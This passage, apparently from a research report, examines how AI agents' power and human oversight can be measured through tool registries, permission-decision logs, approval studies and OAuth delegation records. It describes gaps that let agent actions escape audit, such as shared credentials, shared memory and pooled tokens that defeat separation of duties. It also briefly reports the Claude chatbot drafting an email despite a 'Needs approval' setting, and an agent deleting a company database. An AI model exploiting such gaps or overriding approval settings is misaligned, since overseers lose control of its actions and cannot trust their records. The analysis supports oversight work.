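AI also helps build the tools. Stein found traces of AI help, such as a coding agent listed as co-author of a change, in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. This help may speed up growth in the range of actions agents can take, but it doesn't mean that agents are equipping themselves, since a person may well have asked for each server and decided to publish it.

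These figures all come from the paper. Stein's blog post for the institute gives different numbers for several of them. It puts the starting share of action tools at 24%, not 27%. It also puts the AI-assisted share of new servers at 55% and the growth in payment servers at 46 to over 1,200. Those series end in January 2026, a month before the paper's, which probably explains most of the gap.

### From downloads to power

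Download counts measure how often a tool is installed, not how often agents call it. Stein's example of a typical download is someone adding a browser tool to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that people often create for one job and then delete. A team whose automated tests start 50 such machines a day could add 50 downloads a day even if no agent ever calls the tool, while an accountant who installed a payment server in January and has used it every day since adds one. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, not which ones they rely on in routine work. The calls appear in private logs, including those of model providers.

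Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. The top 13 on each registry received 79.3% of downloads on NPM and 42.9% on PyPI. A few popular packages could therefore account for much of the rise from 27% to 65%, and Stein accepts that mislabelling some of them could affect the results. Microsoft's Playwright, a widely used general-purpose server, lets an agent operate a web browser, and developers commonly use it to test their own websites. An agent that clicks through an unfinished online shop is using an action tool, but it has little power over anyone.

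The data don't include private or built-in tools. Firms write tools for their own systems and have no reason to publish them. A user who switches on a ready-made connector in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't download a package, so download counts miss it. Coding agents usually come with a shell, so the registries can miss the most powerful tool an agent has. Stein describes the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents. This is right for the variety of actions but not for how often agents take them.

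Smithery's own use counts, which include servers hosted online, give a partial check on the download counts. Stein reports that IT tools made up 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads, and concludes that the sample leans slightly towards developers. The paper's appendix gives lower figures for Smithery, so the sample may lean further towards developers than Stein concludes.

Download counts may also cover less of what agents use if the share of *remote-only* servers keeps rising. Agents connect to these servers over the internet, so nobody has to install them. Afsar reports that their share of the official MCP registry, which is separate from Smithery, rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between 14 July and 22 August 2026, but cautions that two readings aren't enough to establish a trend.

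The applications that use MCP servers may be better evidence. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) collected 1,723 of these applications from GitHub and found that 85.2% set up their servers in configuration files. Such a file shows which servers a developer chose to connect, which is closer to a grant of access than a download is. But the files are harder to find because developers don't use a common name for them, and private firms' files are not on public GitHub.

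### Broken, changed and duplicate tools

A server listed in a registry may not work. Afsar randomly selected 400 servers from those in the official registry that run locally and install through NPM, and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of these, 195 (48.8%) responded properly, 53 needed credentials, and 150 (37.5%) failed to start. Some of those that failed might have worked on a second attempt, and Stein's requirement of at least one star probably excluded many abandoned projects. Even so, a count of published tools probably includes many that no agent can use.

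Servers also change after publication. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or internet address. In 370 cases the server had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it has no record of changes in what the tools do.

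Stein's series has a related weakness, because it dates tools by when their server was created but takes the list of tools from a later README. For servers created before October 2025, it uses the README as it stood on 1 October 2025. A server that started in December 2024 with two tools for reading files and later gained one for deleting them would count as having had all three from the start. Some of the early action tools may therefore be later additions, in which case the share of action tools rose more steeply than the series shows.

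In a newer count, Tang and colleagues gathered servers from 17 marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tools, about seven and a half times Stein's total. The difference doesn't measure growth, because the totals depend heavily on method. Tang and colleagues took tools from source code instead of READMEs, used many more catalogues and did not require a star. They classified 15% of tools as software development, compared with Stein's 67%. But they had separate categories for infrastructure, data, the web and AI, and much of what those contain would probably fall under Stein's single category for IT systems.

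To discount duplicates, they grouped tools that do the same job, such as the 18 that send an email through Gmail. The 953,172 tools they could place fell into 58,915 groups, an average of about 16 per group. The grouping isn't exact, since only 85% of the pairs they sampled from within a group were comparable. But if someone repeated the count every few months, the number of groups would be a better indicator of a growing action space than the number of tools, because a nineteenth tool for sending Gmail would raise the tool count without letting agents do anything new.

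### Registries as an early signal

Stein presents registries as an early and cheap source on how people use agents, though not necessarily the best one, that can help decide where surveys, interviews and requests for private usage data are worthwhile. His main example is an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar, which an independent developer published on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made Google Calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August, so anyone watching GitHub had four to eight months' notice. Similarly, a server for Coinbase cryptocurrency wallets appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official one followed in April.

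The examples show that a registry can give early notice, but not how reliably it does. With 177,000 tools on record, almost any feature that a large company launches will resemble some earlier tool. A better test would take the tools that were new in one month and count how many reached a mass-market product within a year. If only a few did, regulators who followed the registries would spend most of their time on tools that never became widely used.

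The move to general-purpose tools weakens the signal further. A regulator can infer from a new server for filing tax returns that agents may soon file them, whereas another browser tool could be for almost anything. Stein suggests tracking published skills, which are files of instructions, because they often describe a specific job even when the tools they rely on are general. He also expects registry counts to stop being useful if agents start to write their own tools as needed, since nobody would have to publish those.

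## How much an agent may do without asking

An agent connected to a tool may still need permission to use it. For example, a coding agent with a shell can run almost any command, but its settings may make it wait for a person to confirm each one. The share of actions that go ahead without confirmation indicates how much people leave to the agent, and coding agents log the decisions needed to compute it.

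### One decision and its record

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent proposes to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. Before running it, Claude Code first applies any rules that forbid the command or require a prompt, according to Anthropic. It then allows actions that the user's saved rules permit, along with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. It asks the user about anything else, and the user can choose "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" or "No". In *auto mode*, these remaining actions go instead to a classifier, an AI model that blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

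Claude Code then writes an event called `tool_decision`. In simplified form, it might look like this:

`tool_name: Bash, tool_use_id: 4471, decision: accept, source: user_temporary`

The `tool_use_id` links the decision to a later event, `tool_result`, which shows how long the command ran and whether it succeeded. A rejected call has no `tool_result`. Unless the firm has switched on more detailed logging, the decision event names the tool but not the command, so running the tests and deleting a folder both appear as `Bash`.

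The most informative field about human control is `source`. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference guide to these events, lists six values:

| Source | What happened | What it implies about human control |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | A rule, a setting, the current mode or an earlier choice decided the matter without a prompt | Nobody looked at this call, though somebody may have approved its kind earlier |
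| `hook` | A script that the user or firm installed returned the decision | People had control when they wrote the script |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" | A person approved this call and future ones like it |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes", either once or, for some file access, for the whole session | A person approved this call and perhaps some later ones |
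| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | A person stopped the call |
| `user_abort` | The user closed the prompt without answering | The call stopped, but perhaps nobody objected to it |

These meanings hold when a person works with Claude Code directly. When another program runs it, calls that match a saved choice keep the person's label. Suppose the engineer chooses "don't ask again" for `npm test` and the agent runs the tests 50 times. The log of an interactive session would show one `user_permanent` decision and 49 `config` decisions, while the log of a session started by a program would show 50 `user_permanent` decisions. The engineer clicked once in both cases, but a dashboard would show 98% auto-approval for the interactive session and 0% for the program's session.

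The `config` value also covers several cases that the event doesn't distinguish: a firm's policy, a user's own rule, a mode that lets everything through, and a tool that can't do any harm. Since version 2.1.216, it has also covered permission requests that fail for technical reasons, which Claude Code previously logged as `user_reject`. A firm that updated Claude Code could therefore see fewer logged human refusals even if nobody behaved differently.

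A separate event records each switch between permission modes, but a session that starts in a permissive mode and stays there produces no such event. Newer versions of Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, avoid this problem by recording the mode with each decision. Cowork also logs the classifier's verdict, which may be `allow`, `block`, `no_verdict` or `unavailable`. It denies the call when the verdict is `no_verdict` or `unavailable`, so someone who counts only rejections can mistake a network fault for caution.

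*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar event in OpenAI's Codex, but its source can only be the configuration or the user. Codex also logs its approval policy at the start of every conversation.

### From events to indicators

Two indicators need only the decision events. If N is the number of decisions in a period,

auto-approved share = accepted decisions with source `config` or `hook` / N

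rejected share = all rejected decisions / N

Suppose a log holds 200 decisions. Rules accepted 170 and rejected 4. The user saw the other 26, accepted 22, rejected 3 and closed one prompt without answering. The auto-approved share is 85% and the rejected share is 4%, but the user turned down or dismissed 4 of 26 prompts, or about 15%. The 15% is a better sign of the user's attention, because the 4% depends mostly on how many decisions the rules handled.

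Some rejections are automatic. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in manual mode when a program runs them without specifying a mode, and then deny any call that needs approval unless a rule, a script or that program approves it. A high share of rejected calls in such runs may just mean that nobody was there to approve them.

The other two indicators, interruptions per turn and running time between human inputs, require data from whole sessions. A *turn* runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Running time is harder to measure because a turn can include waits for approval. A 40-minute turn might consist of 4 minutes of work, a 30-minute wait for an engineer to approve a command, and 6 more minutes of work. The agent would then never have worked for more than 6 minutes without human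 input. Claude Code can record these waits only if someone turns on its tracing feature, which is off by default.

### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Most of the public figures on these indicators come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which used data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic can link requests into complete sessions and see turns, interruptions and approvals, but the data cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. The public API, through which other firms' applications send requests to Anthropic's models, covers thousands of customers with many kinds of agents. Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it analysed each tool call separately.

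Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Claude Code then asked about each action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may only reflect users eventually changing the setting.

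The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions before the study came out on 18 February, a user had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning, so the difference between 20% and 40% doesn't show how much individual users changed.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, also rose, from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as evidence that better models weren't the only cause. That seems fair, but the measure depends on so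 few turns that a small group of users can shift it a lot by changing their habits.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. An agent can therefore leave important choices to its user without any permission event, although a reply in the chat isn't a verifiable authorisation.

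Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its API traffic, using the instructions and conversation around each one. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

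Claude also gave each call a score from 1 to 10 for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be acting, and another for risk. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls:

| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of system health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Putting fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
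| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

An agent that checks system health all day may never ask for permission and still have hardly any power. Measuring an agent's power therefore requires measuring the consequences of its actions as well as how freely it acts. These risk scores measure consequences only roughly, since Claude had no fixed criteria for each level. For example, a score of 2.2 seems low for trading cryptocurrency.

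### What the classified calls leave out

The 73% figure may overstate human involvement. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain messages from people who aren't steering the agent, such as comments it is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in its traffic.

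Since simulated actions look the same as real ones in this traffic, the 0.8% could include emails that never reached a customer. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying conversations to check.

Sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If a coding agent edits files 2,000 times while a finance agent makes one transfer, the coding agent is 2,000 times as likely to appear in any one draw. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but its share of agents may be different.

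To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group of calls with too few calls or customers. This omission matters most for measuring power, because one agent may have a lot of power in a deployment that few customers share. If a single bank used an agent to freeze accounts, or two hospitals used one to allocate beds, neither use would appear as a group in the results. Such deployments could grow considerably before enough customers had similar ones for the group to appear.

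### How people answer the prompts

Anthropic said in February that it planned to extend the analysis. The closest thing to an update is its August product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which gives newer figures on approvals. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans.

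This means auto-approval data from before August can't be compared directly with later data. Until August, a session without permission prompts usually meant that somebody had changed a setting, but now it may occur with the default settings.

Before the change, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans for a whole piece of work. Many had also stopped most prompts from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that are nearly as broad, such as `Bash(python:*)`. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, but even in the second case, about 24% of all active users had a very broad rule. Kapner and colleagues found broad grants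 in 12.6% of the public setups that had settings or hook files. Personal settings that never reach a public repository may explain some of the difference.

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked the command in 937 of the same cases (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and allowed 6 that testers refused.

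The testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product. A fuller comparison would count how many harmless commands each side refused. Still, with a refusal rate of only 13.6%, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for the prompts to be a dependable check. Refusals also dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

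These results suggest caution about any indicator that treats required approval as a substantial limit on an agent. Chen and colleagues give an agent half credit for an outcome that also requires the user's agreement. If users stop only about one dangerous command in seven, half credit understates what the agent can do in practice.

### Lost oversight or a different kind of supervision

Anthropic interprets rising auto-approval as a sign that users now let their agents run and step in when something goes wrong, though it could also mean that users have stopped supervising them. The company's main evidence for its interpretation is that interruptions rise along with auto-approval.

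Some increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because a user who gets prompts can stop a bad command by clicking "No", while a user without prompts has to interrupt. Suppose a new user answers four prompts per turn, rejects 3% of them, and interrupts 5% of turns. That makes 0.12 rejections and 0.05 interruptions, or 0.17 corrections per turn. An experienced user who has no prompts and interrupts 9% of turns makes 0.09 corrections per turn. Interruptions have nearly doubled, but corrections have fallen by almost half. The four prompts per turn are invented, so this doesn't prove that supervision has declined, but it does mean that we can't tell from the interruption rate alone.

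The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, which is clearly supervision. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company treats fewer interventions as a good sign among its staff and more interruptions as a good sign among its customers. Both could be right, so neither a rise nor a fall in the count is evidence of good supervision without information about the results.

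Approving each command probably never gave users much oversight, since they approved 97% of prompts and caught so few planted commands. This weakens the argument that they have lost oversight. Whether interrupting the agent has replaced the little oversight they had is unproven. Interruption also can't work for every action, because some may finish before a person notices. Software is unusually easy to test and correct, but the office assistant can buy a ticket in a second, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

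Better data could separate the two explanations, and firms that have turned on tracing already have some of it in their logs. Claude Code's traces separately record how long each tool call waits for a permission decision. If people approve a long, unfamiliar command in under a second, they can't have read it. If they take longer over risky commands than over routine ones, they are probably paying attention. A long wait alone is weak evidence of attention, since the user may have been away from the computer.

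Comparing the same people before and after they switch to auto-approval would also help, as would counting interruptions per hour of running time, since longer turns give more opportunity to interrupt. Claude Code counts keyboard activity time separately from the time the agent spends working, which could help show whether anyone was present during long turns. The most direct test would be to plant harmless but suspicious-looking actions in auto-approved sessions and measure how many users stop them, and how quickly. Anthropic's testers faced this kind of test only for prompts.

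### How five products ask for permission

A product's design also affects these indicators. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in late May and early June. They set up each agent with a new account and, where the product allowed it, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They tried the same kinds of tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

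| Product | How it asked | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Each permission had three settings: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" | Turn off the automatic approvals that sometimes occurred under "Needs approval", short of removing the tool |
| Claude Cowork | It prompted for access, such as deleting files in a folder | Withdraw access from a session that already had it |
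| ChatGPT, chat mode | It prompted for every action that a permission covered | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | It worked in a remote browser without permission prompts | Set any permissions for that browser |
| Codex | It prompted by default, with an optional AI review | Use the AI review for some tools but not others |

The two ChatGPT modes differ most. In chat mode, ChatGPT needed the user's approval every time it used Gmail, while in agent mode it could open Gmail in the remote browser without asking. The auto-approved share would be zero in chat mode, and agent mode would produce no permission decisions to count. The share would therefore not measure how much the user trusted the agent in either mode.

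Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial products tend to make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely see or control. None of the 21 agent-permission designs they reviewed, mostly from research papers, combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Only six of the designs clearly let users change their minds later, and the products did better than most of the designs on this point. All five products are closed-source, so the researchers could observe only what happened on screen and, for the Claude chatbot, in the browser's log. Some of the settings may have changed since.

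The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval", and the entry for the call in the browser log contained `approvalRequired: false`. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude why it had done this, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. An auditor who had only the account's settings would have concluded that a person approved the draft.

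## On whose authority an agent acts

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Approval records show whether somebody allowed an action, but not who the principal was. That depends on how the agent identified itself to the system where the action took effect. If an AI office assistant emails a hotel for an engineer about a late arrival, the mail server's log might name the engineer, the assistant, both or neither.

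### Four ways to sign in

An agent can use the engineer's own credentials, such as her password, a browser in which she has already logged in, or a copy of her access token. It can use a *service account*, which belongs to software and which several programs may share. It can have an identity of its own, or it can use that identity while stating that it acts on behalf of the engineer. The entry for the hotel email would look roughly like this in each case:

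| How the agent signs in | Entry in the mail server's log | Can an auditor tell the agent from the person? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's credentials | `user: engineer` | No |
| A shared service account | `user: travel-service` | Yes, but the entry doesn't show which program used the account, or for whom |
| The agent's own identity | `agent: office-assistant` | Yes, but nothing shows that the engineer asked for the email |
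| The agent's identity, on behalf of the engineer | `user: engineer, agent: office-assistant` | Yes, if the server keeps both names |

When an agent uses an engineer's credentials, its actions appear in the server's log as the engineer's, so a count of agent actions from that log is zero. The same thing happens in websites' logs when an agent works in a logged-in browser, as ChatGPT's agent mode can. OAuth is the most common standard for giving an application access to an account without handing over the password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that firms that apply OAuth to agents unchanged end up with either copied user tokens or broad, long-lived keys, and that both destroy accountability.

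### An on-behalf-of exchange

To act on behalf of a named person, an agent needs a token that carries both identities. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* documents how an agent gets one from Entra, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts. Each *agent identity* in Entra comes from a *blueprint*, a template whose permissions the agents made from it can inherit. For the hotel email, the exchange would go as follows:

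1. **The user's token.** The engineer signs in to the assistant's chat application, which obtains a token for her and passes it to the agent's software. This token is addressed to the assistant's blueprint and is no use at the mail server.
2. **The exchange.** The software proves its own identity to Entra and receives a token for the agent. It then sends Entra both tokens, along with the permission it wants, such as sending mail.
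3. **The new token.** Entra checks that the engineer's token is addressed to the right blueprint and that the agent belongs to that blueprint. It then issues a token for the mail server that identifies both the engineer and the assistant.
4. **The call.** The agent sends its request to the mail server with the new token. The server checks the token, sends the email and can log both names.

When the agent acts for the engineer this way, it can do only what its own permissions and her roles both allow, according to Graeber in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. If she can delete calendars but the agent has permission only to send mail, the agent can't delete her calendar. Entra also blocks agents from getting most of its dangerous permissions, such as the one for changing any user's account.

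This protection doesn't apply when an agent acts only under its own identity. According to Microsoft, the agent's token then gives access to everything covered by the permissions an administrator has assigned, without being limited by any user's rights. A permission to read mail could therefore cover every mailbox in the firm.

### The "act" claim

A token contains *claims*, which are statements about whom it concerns, where it is valid and when it expires. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define a claim called `act` that names the party acting for the user. If that party passes the work on, a second `act` claim can sit inside the first. Suppose the office assistant hands the hotel arrangements to a specialised booking agent. The booking agent's token might contain:

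`sub: engineer, act: {sub: booking-agent, act: {sub: office-assistant}}`

The outer `sub` identifies the engineer, on whose behalf both agents act. The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. The sequence from the engineer through both agents to the hotel's system is called a *delegation chain*.

The server that issues a token decides whether to include the `act` claim, so an agent may have been involved even if the claim is missing. Microsoft's documentation describes its own fields for the actor and the subject, so an auditor who searched only for `act` could miss agents in Microsoft's tokens. The standard also doesn't specify what happens when the same agent exchanges tokens twice, so its name may appear twice, which makes a chain of one agent look like a chain of two.

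More importantly, Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to decide access using only the token's main claims and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors named in the token merely as information. The hotel's system would therefore have to give the booking agent the same access whether the request came through the office assistant or through an agent that nobody trusts.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain also does not narrow the permissions at each step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that narrowing depends on what the next agent requests, and that an agent can receive permissions that an earlier link in the chain never had. The standard lets whoever runs the server decide whether it refuses such a request.

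### Why one agent appears in four logs

Microsoft Entra keeps four sign-in logs, one for each type of sign-in. The first covers interactive sign-ins, where a person supplies a password or other proof of identity. The second covers non-interactive sign-ins, where software obtains a token on a user's behalf. The other two cover *service principals*, which are accounts for programs, and *managed identities*, which are accounts whose secrets Microsoft's cloud manages.

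Microsoft Entra has four sign-in logs. None is specifically for agents, and Microsoft warns that agents' sign-ins may appear in any of them. When an assistant emails a hotel on an engineer's behalf, its sign-in goes in the non-interactive user log. When it runs a nightly check under its own identity, the sign-in goes in the service principal log. If its software proves its identity with a managed identity, that step presumably goes in the managed identity log. It is less clear why agents' sign-ins would appear in the interactive log, since agents can't use Entra's sign-in pages. Those entries may be the human sign-ins that start an exchange.

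Some agents also have their own user accounts, so they can work much as an employee does. Their sign-ins go in the non-interactive user log, alongside those of agents acting for real employees. The `agentType` field helps separate agents from people and ordinary programs, but someone who filters only one log will still get a partial count.

Counting rows also undercounts sign-ins, because Entra combines repeated sign-ins that differ only in time. An agent that renews its token every hour may produce a single row for a whole day. An agent can also make many calls with one token, so the number of sign-ins doesn't show how many actions it took.

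Graeber, writing for the security company Red Canary, examined the logs from a May 2026 example in which an agent sent an email on his behalf. The mail log listed both Graeber and the agent. The log of the underlying request recorded the agent's identifier as that of an application, with nothing to mark it as an AI agent. The sign-in log showed that the program was an agent and the user was not. He had to infer from this combination that the agent had acted on behalf of a person, because Microsoft provides no explicit label for that.

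Microsoft's documents don't fully agree on whether its audit logs, which record changes to accounts, distinguish agents. According to a help page for administrators, they don't by default, but the logging guide describes an `agentType` field in those logs. The guide seems to be newer. An auditor should check a few real entries before relying on either.

### Indicators of delegated authority

Where the logs do name both parties, they can supply five indicators of how much authority an agent has received from others.

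| Indicator | How to compute it | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principals | Count the people and organisations for whom the agent obtained tokens in a period | A shared service account hides all of them |
| Highest authority | For each principal, take the permissions that the agent and the principal both have, weight them, and report the largest total | The weights are a choice, and an agent using a person's own credentials has all of that person's rights |
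| Chain length | Count the agents between the principal and the system where the action takes effect | Repeated names lengthen the chain, and agents that pass on work without exchanging tokens are missing from it |
| Further delegation | Check whether the agent can pass permissions to other agents, and which ones | A simple yes or no hides how much it can pass on |
| Duration | Measure the time from the grant until the agent would need a new authorisation | A token's expiry time is too short a measure if the agent can renew the token |

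Principals can be counted in two ways, because a grant may cover more people than ever use the agent. In Graeber's example, the consent that let a client application call the agent had the type `AllPrincipals`, which covers every user in the organisation, but the sign-in entry he examined listed only him. Counting everyone the grant covers comes closer to measuring the agent's capacity, while counting only those who use the agent comes closer to measuring its activity.

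The highest authority among an agent's principals matters because one principal can outweigh all the others. An agent that serves 199 junior staff and the finance director may get nearly all of its authority from the director, which would not be visible in an average.

RFC 8693 has a claim called `may_act`, which names a party that is allowed to act for the user. When present, the claim is a useful record of further delegation, but an agent can also get another agent to do something by sending it a message, and no token records that connection.

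An agent's authority can last longer than its access token. The example tokens in RFC 8693 last for a minute or an hour, but an agent may also receive a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the user is no longer present. Microsoft supports this for background work. The grant then lasts until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it. Revoking the engineer's original token may not end the agent's access, because the standard does not tightly link the token submitted in an exchange to the one issued. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent further down the chain can also keep working after the agent that delegated the work has changed its plan.

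### One agent and 200 employees

All five indicators can have good values without showing the combined access an agent gets by acting for many people. Suppose a firm has 200 employees, each of whom can open their own mailbox and 10 project folders, or 11 resources in total. Five employees can open each folder, so there are 400 folders. The firm lets the office assistant read mail and folders on behalf of any employee.

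Let A be everything the assistant's own permissions allow, and H₁ to H₂₀₀ what each employee may open. The assistant's combined reach is

R = A ∩ (H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ H₂₀₀)

which comes to 200 mailboxes and 400 folders, or 600 resources. That is about 55 times as many as any employee can open. But the highest authority among its principals is only 11 resources, and a reviewer going through the grants one employee at a time would find nothing excessive.

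The assistant's design determines whether it can use all 600 resources. If each employee's session runs separately, with a token for that employee only and no shared memory, each session can reach 11 resources. If 15 employees are using the assistant at once, their sessions together can reach at most 165. These limits hold only if the mail and file servers check every request against the employee's rights and no session can get at another's tokens.

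If the assistant instead stores refresh tokens for everyone in one place, its software can reach all 600 resources even when nobody is signed in. Each token still grants only narrow access, and the logs still record an employee for each action. A service account that can read everything also reaches all 600 resources, but the servers can no longer identify which employee is making a request. The assistant then has to decide who may see what, and an employee might persuade it to open a colleague's folder.

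Shared memory bypasses the separation even when the tokens are perfectly managed. The assistant might read a salary file for a manager on Monday, keep a summary, and use it to answer a clerk's question on Tuesday. The file server would log one legitimate read by the manager's agent and nothing for the clerk. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on, and that a stored result can remain after the access that produced it has ended.

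An agent that combines several people's rights can also defeat controls that rely on two people doing different jobs. Suppose a purchasing clerk can add suppliers but not pay them, and an accountant can pay suppliers but not add them. An assistant serving both could add a false supplier on the clerk's behalf and pay it on the accountant's. The logs would show each person acting within their rights, as they would if the control were working. An auditor would find the problem only by sorting the actions by agent instead of by user.

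Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions solve only part of this problem. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, *Bounded Agents* proposes keeping a history of each session and refusing prohibited combinations. That would help within one person's session, but it would probably miss the false supplier unless the agent's history carried over from the clerk's session to the accountant's.

### Passing permissions down a chain

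*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper from February 2026, proposes that permissions should shrink whenever an agent hands on part of its task. If Kᵢ is the set of permissions at step i, the rule is

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

so no agent can pass on more than it has. The paper wants agents to pass on only what the subtask needs. An office assistant with access to ten folders might give a research agent read-only access to one of them, and the research agent could restrict that further but never widen it.

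The paper suggests enforcing this with *Delegation Capability Tokens*, which wrap a credential in restrictions that each holder can add to. In its example, a token for a Google Drive server allows only reading, and only in one project folder. The paper contrasts this with the Model Context Protocol, which gives a caller full use of a tool and has no built-in way to set limits such as read-only access.

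Some other proposals concern who may delegate. *Meta-permissions* would determine which permissions an agent may give to others, because an agent can be good at a task but a poor judge of whom to trust with it. Such an agent might need an outside verifier to approve the transfer. If an agent's reputation score dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would cancel active tokens along the whole delegation chain.

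The paper also deals with responsibility in long chains. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A may have no contract with C and no way to monitor it. B would therefore send A a signed report on C's work. At certain points, which the paper calls *liability firebreaks*, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

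If permissions shrank at each step, a long chain would indicate that actions are hard to attribute, not that the last agent is powerful. But the rule applies to each branch separately, so the assistant could give one agent the right to read a file and another the right to send email, then pass the file's contents from the first to the second. B's signed report is also weaker evidence than an independent record, since B has an interest in making its subcontractor look good.

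Cancelling a whole chain is also a problem when agents serve several principals, because one person's withdrawal shouldn't cut off everyone else. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that removes single links and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid path leads to it.

These are design proposals, and *AIP* (2026) notes that the DeepMind paper included no protocol or implementation. *AIP* proposes a protocol in which each agent in a chain adds to a signed token that carries identity, restrictions and a record of the work.

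### Where the standards stand

The draft that has advanced furthest at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. A working group has adopted it and replaced it with `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. In the July text, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, explain how to apply existing standards to agents and define no new protocol. This could make agents easier to identify but won't by itself fill the gaps in RFC 8693.

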